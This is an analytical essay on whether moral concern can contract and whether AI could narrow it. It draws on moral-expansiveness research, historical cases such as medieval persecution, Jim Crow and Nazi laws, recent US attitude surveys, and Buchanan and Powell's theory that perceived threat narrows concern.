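# Can moral concern contract, and could AI narrow it?

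## What the moral circle is, and what would count as its contraction

The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or a society extends moral concern, which means treating a being's interests as a reason to help it or not to harm it. Most people feel the most concern for family and friends, who are at the centre of the circle, less for strangers and foreigners, and less still for animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and argued that the circle has expanded over history. Presumably it can also contract. But anyone who claims that a new technology is contracting it needs a definition of contraction that is strict enough to exclude changes they merely dislike.

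Philosophers and psychologists have not agreed on a definition of the moral circle. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note this disagreement in *When development constricts our moral circle* and, for their own purposes, define the circle in terms of a sense of obligation to help or protect others. That is a little narrow for the present question. Someone can think that a pig's pain is a reason not to kick it without feeling any duty to look after pigs, and losing even that minimal restraint would matter a good deal for the pig's welfare.

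### Scoring a moral circle

Singer's circle has an inside and an outside, so the first psychologists to study it asked people which beings they would include or leave out. The answers depended on the wording. People who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include, according to *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018). An in-or-out question also doesn't measure how much more someone cares about a daughter than a dolphin when both are inside the circle.

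*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single line with four zones. Its Moral Expansiveness Scale lists 30 entities, three in each of ten categories, and respondents place each in one zone. The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that they think deserve the "highest level of moral concern and standing" and for whose treatment they feel personally responsible. The outer circle (2 points) is for moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for minimal concern and no obligation. Outside the boundary (0 points) are entities for which they think concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Totals run from 0 to 90.

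Among 117 Americans, the average total was 44.21, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much people's scores vary) of 12.30. Each category can score up to 9. Family and friends averaged 8.90, and fellow citizens, neighbours and co-workers averaged 6.40. Outgroups, meaning people someone sees as belonging to a different group from their own, averaged 4.52. Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows averaged 3.85. Murderers, terrorists and child molesters scored lowest at 1.10, well below trees and rose bushes.

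Ruth, an invented American respondent, starts at 44. She places 27 of the 30 entities somewhere inside her boundary and leaves out a terrorist, a child molester and a rose bush. The table shows two ways her answers might have changed a year later.

| Entity | Ruth at the start | After a narrowing | After a reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Foreign citizen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody with different religious beliefs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
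| Member of the opposing political party | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| American citizen | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Somebody from her neighbourhood | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Co-worker | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The other 23 entities | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 44 | 39 | 44 |

The narrowing lowers the total by five points. Three of those points come from refugees and political opponents, who leave the circle altogether, reducing it to 25 entities. The other two come from foreigners and people of other faiths, who stay inside but count for less. In the last column, refugees, foreigners and people of other faiths together lose three points, while Ruth's compatriots, neighbours and colleagues together gain three. This is reallocation, a shift of concern from some beings to others with no clear fall in the total.

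Ruth's family already has the maximum score, so if the concern she withdrew from foreigners had gone to her children instead of her co-workers, the scale would show only the loss. Each entity also gets one line, however many beings it covers. "Foreign citizen" stands for nearly eight billion people and "co-worker" for perhaps a few dozen, so a steady total is weak evidence that little has changed. A five-point drop in one person may also be noise. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues retested 307 people on a ten-entity version of the scale after five weeks, and the two sets of scores correlated at only .61, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

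### Four kinds of contraction

Moral concern contracts when fewer beings receive it, when they get less weight, when people will sacrifice less for them, or when the norms that protect them weaken. Ruth's answers show the first two of these changes.

Willingness to sacrifice for others needs its own evidence, because people can express sympathy on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Crimston and colleagues asked 119 Americans to imagine a shortage of organs at a local hospital and rate how likely they would be to give a kidney to each of seven people, including a refugee and a convicted murderer. Scores on the scale correlated with willingness to donate at .25, and the donations were only hypothetical. So a person could quite easily keep refugees in the outer circle for years while gradually becoming unwilling to give any money or time, or take any risk, on their behalf.

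Norms belong to a society more than to any one respondent. They include laws, and also informal expectations, such as that neighbours will object if a man beats his dog. Norms can weaken while every individual's survey answers stay the same, which probably makes this the easiest kind of contraction to miss.

Helping can also fall because people have less to give. A household that loses half its income and halves its donations has kept its priorities. Marshall and colleagues make a similar point about people who care about climate change but do not install solar power because it is expensive. Concern should be judged by the sacrifice people make relative to their means. If the household stops donating but still eats at restaurants, or does not restore its donations when its income recovers, its concern has probably fallen too.

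### Hard cases

Suppose a society stops honouring its gods and ancestors because people have come to think that the gods do not exist and the dead want nothing. On a literal count, its moral circle includes far fewer beings, but this is not contraction, because people have changed their minds about the facts and do not believe they are ignoring anyone's interests. It would be contraction if they still believed that a dead grandmother wanted someone to tend her grave, but no longer saw this as a reason to tend it.

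People abuse this exemption. "They don't feel it the way we do" is also a belief about the facts, and a convenient one. In research that Crimston and colleagues review, people who were about to eat meat were less likely to include animals in their moral circle. So the exemption should cover only beings that actually have no interests to harm. Someone who sincerely believes that a creature feels no pain has still contracted the circle if the creature does feel pain. A believer in ancestral spirits will object to how this rule treats the spirits, but a rule could satisfy him only by assuming that they exist.

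The second case is a parent who used to send $2,000 a year to a malaria charity and now puts it towards her son's rent. She is reallocating her concern, unless her son's need has changed. If he has just lost his job, for example, she could still be giving him and strangers the same weight as before. Her concern has contracted if strangers lose more than her family gains, say because she gives her son $500 and keeps the rest, though she is no poorer.

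The moral circle can also contract when the public keeps its private sympathies but stops punishing cruelty. Suppose people still wince at the mistreatment of prisoners, and tell pollsters so, but juries no longer convict the guards. This is contraction even if individual feelings haven't changed, because a society's concern also includes its rules and people's willingness to enforce them, and the prisoners have lost both. But as with the poor household, the cause matters. If the courts have closed for lack of money and nobody is prosecuting burglars either, we can't infer anything about concern for prisoners.

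### Whether a narrower circle is a loss

Marshall and colleagues asked children aged five to ten whether a bystander had to help a child who had fallen over or was hungry. In Germany and the United States, younger children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help, while older children thought only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought friends and strangers had to help, and in Uganda older children were even more likely than younger ones to think so. The researchers take no position on how wide a child's concern should be. The older German children may have learned that parents have special responsibilities, which is not obviously a loss of moral concern.

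An old Christian doctrine holds that love ought to have an order of this sort, an *ordo amoris*. Augustine, whom Newsday quotes, wrote that "all men are to be loved equally", but that since nobody can do good to everyone, each person should give special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, put God first, then oneself, then one's neighbours, with family ahead of other neighbours. But he thought one should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent.

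On 30 January 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, used the doctrine in a political argument. Catholic World Report's *What is the ‘ordo amoris’?* (2025) records that he told Fox News that "your compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens", but that this "doesn't mean you hate people" from elsewhere. He said that love goes first to family, then to neighbours, community and country, and then to the rest of the world, and that the far left had inverted this order. When the British politician Rory Stewart called the remarks "less Christian and more pagan tribal", Vance asked whether Stewart really thought that he owed a stranger thousands of miles away the same as his own children. The philosopher Edward Feser sided with Vance. He argued that human beings are social animals whose obligations begin in the family and extend through the local community and the nation, and he blamed the idea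 of equal duties to everyone on "liberalism's radical individualism".

Vance has since added a more practical defence. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), he says in his 2026 memoir that a Christian politician has to preserve the social cohesion "that makes charity and generosity possible", and that immigration can erode it. This is an empirical claim, and if it were true, some narrowing of moral concern now might prevent more narrowing later.

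Pope Francis answered the original remarks within two weeks. In *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, Francis (2025) wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" and that we find the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the Good Samaritan, a fraternity "open to all, without exception". This counts against Singer's picture about as much as Vance's, since both start at the centre and work outward, while Francis starts from the dignity of every person. He accepted that a country may defend itself and regulate migration. In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, the theologian Stephen Pope (2026) keeps the idea of an order of love but argues that any Christian version today must give high priority to the world's poorest, at home and abroad. Earlier, in America magazine, he had objected that Vance was using the order of love to justify cancelling or suspending almost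 all US foreign aid.

Impartialists outside the Church appeal to reason rather than a parable. They hold that a stranger's suffering matters as much as the suffering of someone we love, regardless of kinship or distance. They can accept that parents should usually look after their own children, as a sensible division of labour. Some go further and hold, as Marshall and colleagues report, that spending enormous sums on one's own children is wrong when the money could go to strangers. So many strangers are in need that their claims tend to outweigh everything else in such calculations. The blogger Scott Alexander acknowledges this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow* and says he knows of no good solution. He proposes that a country set aside a fixed 1% of its budget for foreigners and spend it as effectively as possible.

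These camps disagree more about how steeply concern should fall with distance than about whether it may fall to zero. Nothing in Aquinas permits indifference to a stranger in extreme need, so a defender of ordered love can agree that something has gone wrong when Ruth moves refugees from 2 to 0. Raymond de Souza, a priest quoted in Catholic World Report's *Pope Francis, Vance clash over ‘ordo amoris’* (2025), thought the quarrel was more about language than theology, and found it hard to hear in the administration's rhetoric any love for the immigrant, "whether properly ordered or not". The camps mainly disagree about a move from 2 to 1 with a matching gain for compatriots. "Contraction" is therefore better used to describe a change than to condemn it, and whether a given contraction is a loss needs a separate argument.

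### The argument in five premises

The fear that AI could narrow the concern of whole populations rests on five premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Moral concern can contract.
2. It responds to what people hear and believe as well as to real conditions.
3. AI systems, by optimization or by design, deliver messages that narrow it.
4. The shifts are large and lasting enough to change a population.
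5. Opposing influences do not cancel them.

Premise 1 is only about possibility, so one well-documented case would establish it. The argument depends more on Premise 2. If moral concern responded only to actual danger and hardship, messages could do little to change it, whether people or AI wrote them. Kirkland et al. (2022) offer tentative support for Premise 2. People's moral circles tended to be smaller where they perceived more inequality, but were unrelated to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of actual income inequality. This is a correlation, and people with narrow concern may see their societies differently.

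Premise 3 covers two routes. A system that picks whatever wins clicks or pleases its user might narrow concern without anyone intending it ("by optimization"), or somebody might build a system to argue that certain beings deserve less ("by design"). Premise 4 is about the size and duration of the effect. If Ruth drops two points after reading something and recovers them by the weekend, no law changes and no refugee is worse off. Premise 5 is about other influences on people, such as foreign colleagues, sermons, novels, and AI systems that argue for kindness. If these widen concern about as much as AI narrows it, the circle will stay roughly where it is even if the other four premises are true.

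## Has moral concern narrowed before?

Premise 1 needs only one good case, but people might still dispute it because the best-known writers on the moral circle have mostly described the circle as growing. The classic statement is in *History of European Morals* (1869), where the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolence at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Singer used the passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* and proposed an explanation for the growth. He argued that people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it suits me" persuades nobody, so they offer reasons that anyone in the group could accept. Such reasons also apply to people outside the group. Someone who grants that a neighbour's pain matters as much as his own will struggle to explain why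 a foreigner's pain doesn't.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker reported that homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. European governments also abolished judicial torture. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery, which had once been legal almost everywhere.

These figures show that people suffer less cruelty than they did, but they don't necessarily show that people receive more concern. Pinker attributes much of the decline to stronger states and to trade. Someone who refrains from attacking a neighbour only for fear of punishment has not widened his moral circle. The abolition of slavery is better evidence of wider concern because it was expensive for those who carried it out. Britain borrowed heavily to compensate its slave owners and kept warships off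 West Africa for decades to stop the slave trade.

Lecky and Pinker both accepted that the long expansion of moral concern can sometimes reverse. Lecky believed that advancing civilisations lose some virtues, such as reverence, as they gain others, and Pinker had to account for two world wars.

### Gods, graves and prisoners

A more radical objection is that the circle appears to have expanded partly because of who does the counting. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that modern writers notice the beings who have entered the circle but define away those who have left. Gods are the largest group to have left. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, and one city made amends to the god Pan after a messenger reported meeting him on the road and hearing that he felt neglected. The dead also receive less concern. William of Wykeham founded New College,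 Oxford, in 1379 and provided ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reports that the prayers have dwindled to two a year. Elsewhere, people have burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them into paint. Animals once held sacred have lost that status. Gwern suggests that "shifting circle" might be a better term.

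Much of this list fails the test set out earlier, since people who conclude that Pan does not exist are not ignoring his interests. Gwern acknowledges this, quoting C. S. Lewis's point that a society does not become more humane when it stops executing witches because it no longer believes in them. But disbelief can't explain neglect by believers, and Gwern argues that they neglect their gods too. Icelanders who worry about disturbing elves still finish the building work, and Japanese temples keep their sacred ground only until it is needed for housing. If someone believes that a spirit wants trees left standing but fells them anyway, his moral concern has contracted, even though he harms no spirit if none exists.

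Farm animals have interests, and factory farming has harmed them on a scale no earlier society could have. But *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a forum summary of the essay, points out that people who enjoyed bear-baiting would presumably have built factory farms if they had known how, so the harm may have grown without any fall in concern. Abortion is harder to classify. Early Roman law required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn, the early Christians condemned infanticide, and abortion has gone from permitted to banned and back in various places. Whether permitting abortion today reflects a contraction of moral concern depends on whether a fetus has interests, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

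Gwern's strongest example is torture, because nobody doubts that prisoners can suffer. Parts of northern Europe used little judicial torture under their own customs, a great deal under Rome, little after Rome fell, and a great deal again when centralising states revived Roman law. They later gave it up. Gwern finds more such cycles in China. He is less convincing on present-day American prisons, because his figures describe a single period. He cites at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement on any given day and a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008. Readers of the forum summary replied that earlier prisons were probably worse.

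The essay shows that concern for some beings has risen and fallen, and that part of what looks like expansion is reallocation. For example, when a college spends on its students the money its founder left for prayers, concern shifts from the dead to the living. Gwern also suspects that much modern mercy depends on security, and that Americans would soon execute traitors again if a traitor could endanger the country. War does narrow concern, but concern has also narrowed in countries that were not being invaded.

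### Four reversals in peacetime

Around the year 1000, rulers in western Europe rarely persecuted heretics, and Jews in many towns lived and traded among Christians with little official interference. Then the king of France had a group of heretics burned at Orléans in 1022. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general assembly of the Church, ordered Jews to wear distinguishing dress and barred them from public office, and in 1290 Edward I expelled them from England. R. I. Moore argued in *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987) that these measures and the growing segregation of lepers had a common cause. He attributed them mainly to clerks and officials rather than to popular hatred. In his account, these men were building stronger kingdoms and a stronger Church, and they gained power by defining enemies whom only they could identify and punish.

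Moore's critics mostly accept the events but dispute the pattern. In *Communities of Violence* (1996), David Nirenberg found that attacks on Jews and Muslims in fourteenth-century Aragon and southern France often grew out of local quarrels, and that some, such as the stoning of Jewish quarters in Holy Week, were near-rituals that marked boundaries and let the groups go on living side by side. Carole Rawcliffe's *Leprosy in Medieval England* (2006) describes lepers who attracted alms and prayers as well as fear. Crowds also sometimes acted without waiting for the clergy. At Soissons in 1114, a mob burned suspected heretics while the bishop was away asking for advice. These objections weaken the idea that persecution was a single system, but they don't change the fact that England's Jews lost their legal protection and were then expelled. The norms that protected them contracted, though nobody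 can now find out whether the average English villager cared less about Jews in 1290 than in 1190.

Historians can trace the hardening of slavery in colonial Virginia through its laws. In the 1650s Anthony Johnson, who had arrived from Africa in bondage some thirty years earlier, owned 250 acres there and won a lawsuit against a white neighbour over an African servant whom Johnson claimed. The colony already had slaves, but African descent did not yet determine whether a person was enslaved. In 1662 the assembly made slavery hereditary through the mother. In 1667 it declared that baptism did not free a slave, and in 1669 that a master who killed a slave while punishing him had committed no felony. A 1691 law made owners who freed a slave pay to send him out of the colony, and in 1723 free Black men lost the vote.

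Edmund Morgan argued in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that a rebellion in 1676, in which poor whites and Black bondsmen fought on the same side, frightened the planters into encouraging racial contempt. Winthrop Jordan, in *White over Black* (1968), put more weight on English contempt for Africans that predated these laws. If Jordan is right, the colonists had less concern to lose, and the laws came to reflect contempt they already felt. Either way, the protective norms contracted, and free Black people lost much of their standing. Some protection shifted to white servants. The slave code of 1705 also forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order, and guaranteed servants some food, money or goods when their terms ended.

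After the American Civil War, constitutional amendments made former slaves citizens and barred states from denying men the vote because of race. Roughly 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South that ended in 1877. Southern whites then took the vote away from Black men, at first through violence and fraud, and from 1890 through laws that imposed poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

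Most southern whites probably cared no less about their Black neighbours in 1904 than in 1870, since many had never accepted them as equals. The bigger change was in the North, where voters and politicians were no longer willing to support enforcement of Black citizens' rights. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate never passed it. A survey asking northerners whether Black citizens deserved equal treatment might have found no decline at all, but northerners had become less willing to make sacrifices for it, and the norms of equal treatment weakened along with that willingness.

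German Jews had equal citizenship throughout the country from 1871. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, they numbered about half a million, under 1% of the population. A law passed that April dismissed most Jewish civil servants. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away Jews' citizenship rights and banned them from marrying other Germans, and by the end of 1938 they could not run a business or send a child to a state school. During the war that followed, the regime murdered most of the Jews within its reach.

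In Nazi Germany, the law changed faster than public opinion. Many shoppers ignored the official boycott of Jewish businesses on 1 April 1933, and the historian Ian Kershaw has argued that most Germans were closer to indifference than to fanatical hatred. Indifference was enough for the persecution to proceed, because a dismissed judge needed colleagues who would take risks for him, and few did. How much Nazi broadcasts and schooling added to this indifference is a separate question. But the case leaves little doubt about premise 1. The facts about Jews had not changed, a shortage of money cannot explain the marriage ban, and people who clearly had interests lost nearly every protection a state can give.

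### Attitude surveys since 2020

Surveys have tracked individual attitudes directly in recent decades, and until about 2020 most of the results were encouraging. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) describes research in 33 countries in which self-reported bias fell between 2009 and 2019 on every subject examined, including race, body weight and sexual orientation.

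In the United States, the fall in bias has since stopped or reversed. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analysed data from 2.5 million Americans who visited the Project Implicit website between 2021 and 2024. Visitors say which of two groups they prefer, on a scale from −3 to +3, and take a test of implicit bias that times how quickly they pair each group with good and bad words. Both kinds of bias rose on all seven topics, after declining on most of them since 2007.

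Some of the large percentage increases reflect small changes in raw scores. Self-reported racial bias rose by 79%, but the average only moved from −0.04, a very slight preference for Black people, to −0.01, almost no preference. Some groups shifted more than the average. Conservatives' preference for straight over gay people grew from 0.82 to 1.11, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, while liberals moved slightly the other way. The youngest respondents, who had led the earlier decline in bias, now showed the fastest increases on several topics. Visitors to the site are volunteers, and about two-thirds of them are women. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant so that the years could be compared, but this doesn't make the sample representative of Americans.

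Gallup, which polls random samples, found a similar turn on gay and transgender issues. The table uses figures from its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

| Share of Americans who say that | All adults, peak | All adults, May 2026 | Republicans, peak | Republicans, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 71% (2022–23) | 65% | 55% (2021–22) | 37% |
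| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 71% (2022) | 62% | 56% (2022) | 35% |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 46% (2021) | 38% | 22% (2021) | 5% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points after 1996, then fell by about a seventh of that gain. Republicans' views of the morality of gay relations are back to where they were between 2005 and 2014.

Gallup links the change to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Charlesworth and colleagues also suspect hostile rhetoric from political elites, along with the upheavals of the period, and say that attitudes to transgender people may spill over into attitudes to gay people. Republican support could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if people who disapprove of homosexuality joined the party and people who approve left it. This sorting can't fully explain the decline, because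 the national figures fell too, and independents' acceptance of gay relations fell by eight points. None of these surveys can establish a cause.

It's also debatable how much of this is contraction in the strict sense, since a person can disapprove of gay relationships and still save a gay man from drowning. The decline in support for legal gay marriage is better evidence of contraction, because marriage law is one of the norms that protect gay people.

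Attitudes to immigration swung much further and then swung back. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025 and 29% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Among Republicans, it fell from 88% in 2024 to 48%. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* offers several explanations for the drop: illegal immigration declined, the presidency changed hands, and political messaging shifted. The swing doesn't help establish premise 2, which requires concern to respond to messages as well as to conditions, because the two changed together.

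The swing may not have been a change in moral concern. In 2024, when hostility to immigration was at its recent height, 81% of Americans favoured a path to citizenship for people whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children, the same share as in 2026. Support for deporting everyone in the country illegally rose from 37% in 2019 to 47% in 2024, then fell to 39%. Support for harsh treatment of immigrants already in the country therefore rose much less than the share of people who wanted fewer newcomers, which rose by 27 points.

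### Why people always think morals are declining

If these figures feel intuitively right, that intuition deserves some suspicion, because people have long complained of moral decline. Livy said the same of Rome two thousand years ago. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions that had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less moral. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said yes, and they said so about as often in the early years as in the late ones. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

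Americans' reports of how people behave hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behaviour and values that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, such as whether the respondent had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. More than four million Americans answered them, and the year of the survey explained, on average, less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. The researchers propose that people hear mostly bad news about strangers but forget the bad parts of the past faster than the good, which would make the present look worse than the past whether or not it is. In one of their experiments, participants dated the start of the moral decline they perceived to roughly the year they were born.

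This is a good reason to ignore the general feeling that people are getting crueller, including when somebody blames a new technology for it, but it is much weaker evidence that moral circles never contract. The questions mostly concern everyday kindness and honesty, and people who are kind to strangers in daily life can still vote to expel a minority. When the older surveys did ask about particular groups, respondents did not always report decline, and 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert also fitted a straight line to each series, which would tend to miss a rise followed by an equal fall, like the one in attitudes to immigration. Their data end in 2020, about when the Project Implicit trends turned.

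### How long the reversals lasted

Jews could not live openly in England again until 1656, 366 years after Edward expelled them. Slavery in Virginia continued for two centuries after the law of 1662, and the colony's 1691 ban on interracial marriage remained in some form until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1967. Most Black southerners who lost the vote in the 1890s had died before Congress passed an effective law to restore it in 1965. The Nazi laws lasted at most twelve years, and they ended only because Germany lost the war.

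Swings in opinion have been shorter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the share of Americans wanting less immigration jumped from 41% to 58%, and it took about five years to fall back below its starting point. The share rose again from 2020 to 2024, but that rise was reversed within a year. Some of the biases that Project Implicit tracks also rose around 2016 and resumed their decline about a year later. The fall in acceptance of gay relations has lasted four years so far.

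The comparison is rough, because historians write more about persecutions that lasted than about those that soon died out. But contractions plausibly last longer once they are in law, because people who have lost the vote can't vote to get it back, and people who have been driven out are no longer there as neighbours or friends. Outsiders had to undo three of the four legal reversals: the Union army in Virginia, Congress in the southern states and the Allied armies in Germany. For premise 4, this means that even a fairly short shift in attitudes can do lasting harm if it continues long enough to change a law.

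## The theory that perceived threat narrows concern

People who strip a minority of its protections usually describe it as dangerous. The Nazis told Germans that Jews were destroying their country, and according to Edmund Morgan, Virginia's planters encouraged racial contempt because a rebellion had frightened them. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have built a theory around this pattern, first in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) and then in a book. They think moral circles shrink in response to perceived threat, meaning the belief, true or false, that an outgroup endangers one's own group.

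### Armour for bad times

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), start with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet when they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so fleas in safe water do better without it.

Buchanan and Powell propose that humans exclude outsiders in the same conditional way. Early human groups often competed for scarce food, and strangers could raid them, infect them with unfamiliar diseases or eat without contributing. There were no courts or markets to make dealing with strangers safe. But a group that shunned every stranger went without trade, allies and marriage partners from elsewhere. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who excluded outsiders when they detected danger and were more open when they didn't. Buchanan and Powell accept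 that this response may be more like a dial than a switch, since people can be more or less exclusive, and can welcome some outsiders while shutting out others.

This theory is more hopeful than some readings of human evolution. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu argue that morality evolved to maximise cooperation in small groups, and that people urgently need biomedical enhancement to cope with today's threats to human existence. Buchanan and Powell would rather change the environment.

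However, they consider inclusive morality a "luxury good". They expect it to spread widely and last only where people are fairly safe, healthy and prosperous, and have institutions that let them deal peacefully with strangers. They point out that mass movements against slavery and cruelty to animals arose at roughly the time productivity began to rise rapidly in Britain and western Europe. They also cite recessions and failed states, where hostility to outsiders tends to rise.

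Buchanan and Powell draw some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. Players from societies with developed markets tend to offer fairer splits than players from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell infer that people learn to treat strangers fairly where strangers are useful to them.

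Safety and wealth make wider concern possible, but somebody still has to argue for it. British abolitionists, for example, sent freed slaves on speaking tours, circulated drawings of the conditions on slave ships, and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. Safety also doesn't make people impartial. Buchanan and Powell think that favouritism towards one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to other groups does, so a society that feels safe may stop persecuting foreigners long before it cares much about them.

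### When the danger is imaginary

The theory bears on premise 2 because it doesn't require the danger to be real. For an early human, trusting a murderous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a missed chance to trade, so evolution would have favoured a bias towards suspicion. Buchanan and Powell connect this to the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's argument that people tend to conclude that a whole outgroup is violent after learning of one member's violence, but don't generalise in the same way from a kind act.

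People also learn about outsiders from parents, teachers and leaders. This spares them from having to learn of a danger by being harmed, but it leaves them vulnerable to anyone who gains from frightening them. In Nazi Germany, a manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would wish to be treated, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The manual also told them to teach that Jews were dangerous. Pupils who trusted their teachers had no easy way to check this claim.

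The eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is a useful case because it treated unarmed members of its own society as a threat. Eugenicists claimed that crime, poverty and drunkenness came from inherited defects, and that charity and welfare were helping people with these defects have more children than everyone else. They warned that civilisation would collapse unless somebody stopped them. A 1926 catechism from the American Eugenics Society calculated what it would cost if a single family, the "Jukes", went on reproducing. Eugenicists raised fears of infection, freeloading and coming scarcity, all dangers that Buchanan and Powell list for early human groups, in some of the richest societies that had ever existed. Several of those societies went on to sterilise people by force.

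Imaginary threats can also become real. If one group wrongly believes that another is hostile and arms itself, the second group has reason to arm too, and each can then cite the other's weapons as evidence of a threat. A government can create harsh conditions directly, for instance by starting a war, instead of persuading people that they are under threat.

If Buchanan and Powell are right about false beliefs, a speaker can narrow concern just by changing what people believe about the world. The speaker doesn't have to mention morality, and doesn't always have to lie. On Leslie's account, an accurate report of one violent crime could lead people to a false belief about millions of other people. Buchanan and Powell add that success depends partly on communication technology, "from the printing press to Twitter". They also hold that tolerant norms struggle to take root among people who feel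 threatened. This makes premise 5 harder to reject, because kinder messages might not cancel frightening ones, even if people hear equal amounts of both.

### What would count against it

Buchanan and Powell write that falsifiability "is no longer treated as the gold standard". They say that to refute their theory, a critic would have to show that it can't explain most of the moral progress and regression it is meant to cover.

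Persecutors nearly always claim to be afraid, so a theory that accepts imaginary threats as well as real ones can explain almost any persecution after the fact. The eugenicists, for example, may have despised the poor first and decided they were dangerous later. To test whether fear narrows concern, researchers have to measure fear before concern falls, or make some people more afraid and see whether their concern falls too. The theory predicts that it will, even if nothing about the outgroup has changed, and that concern will recover when the fear subsides. If experimenters reliably frightened people about an outgroup and their concern for it stayed the same, that would seriously weaken the theory and much of the case for premise 2.

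Jain history is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since Jains were refusing to kill animals more than two thousand years before any economy industrialized. Buchanan and Powell reply that Asian vegetarians may have been trying to escape the cycle of reincarnation, without caring about animals for their own sake. But the *Acaranga Sutra*, one of the oldest Jain texts, condemns killing on the ground that all creatures hate pain. Jains have always been a small minority, however, and the theory concerns what becomes widespread.

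The northern retreat from Reconstruction is harder for this theory to explain. Most northern voters had little reason to feel endangered by Black southerners in 1890, and weariness seems to explain their loss of interest better than fear does. Buchanan and Powell fairly say they don't expect to explain every aspect of every regression, but this case suggests that concern can contract without perceived threat.

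### Whether the evolutionary story is needed

The philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke doubts that anyone knows enough about the minds of early humans to choose between competing accounts of them. In *The Space Between*, Clarke (2019) argues that children could simply learn to favour their own group. Close relatives do most of the childcare, often in segregated places, so children learn that people who look like them are the ones who give them what they want. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that ethnocentrism appears at about the age of three, but children could have learned it by then. Clarke's own account starts with mothers sharing childcare with grandmothers, siblings and neighbours, rather than with men fighting wars, as the usual account does.

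She concedes that her version might change the practical lessons very little, since people would probably still grow up more generous if they felt safe. Buchanan and Powell (2019), in *Reply to Comments*, accept some of their critics' points but maintain that none undermines the book's core. They seem to be right for this argument, because Premise 2 requires only that frightening beliefs narrow concern, whether people inherited this tendency or learned it at home. Where the tendency came from would matter more to someone trying to get rid of it.

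In a footnote, Clarke raises a problem that may be more damaging to the theory than her main argument. A water flea can grow armour only during a short period, and then keeps the same form for life. The 2016 article likewise described a response to cues that people detect "during development". If people's moral circles were also fixed in childhood, frightening a country's adults would do little, and the effects of frightening its children would take decades to show. Clarke thinks the theory would be better modelled on a trait that can switch on and off throughout life. Buchanan and Powell's examples also require a trait like this, since most of the people who supported forced sterilisation had presumably grown up before they heard the case for it. The jump in American opposition to immigration after September 2001 also suggests that adults can change quickly, at least in their views on policy.

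The evidence for one of the cues, infectious disease, is also contested. Buchanan and Powell draw on research that links high rates of disease to stronger in-group bias. But Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, compared 122 countries and found that people favour their in-group less where government works better, even after allowing for disease. Disease had little or no relationship with favouritism within major world regions. *Impartial Institutions, Pathogen Stress and the Expanding Social Network* (2014), by Hruschka and other colleagues, reports follow-up experiments in eight societies, where participants could follow an impartial rule or ignore it to benefit their own group. Those from societies with better public services and more secure food supplies were more inclined to follow the rule, and disease again made no clear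 difference.

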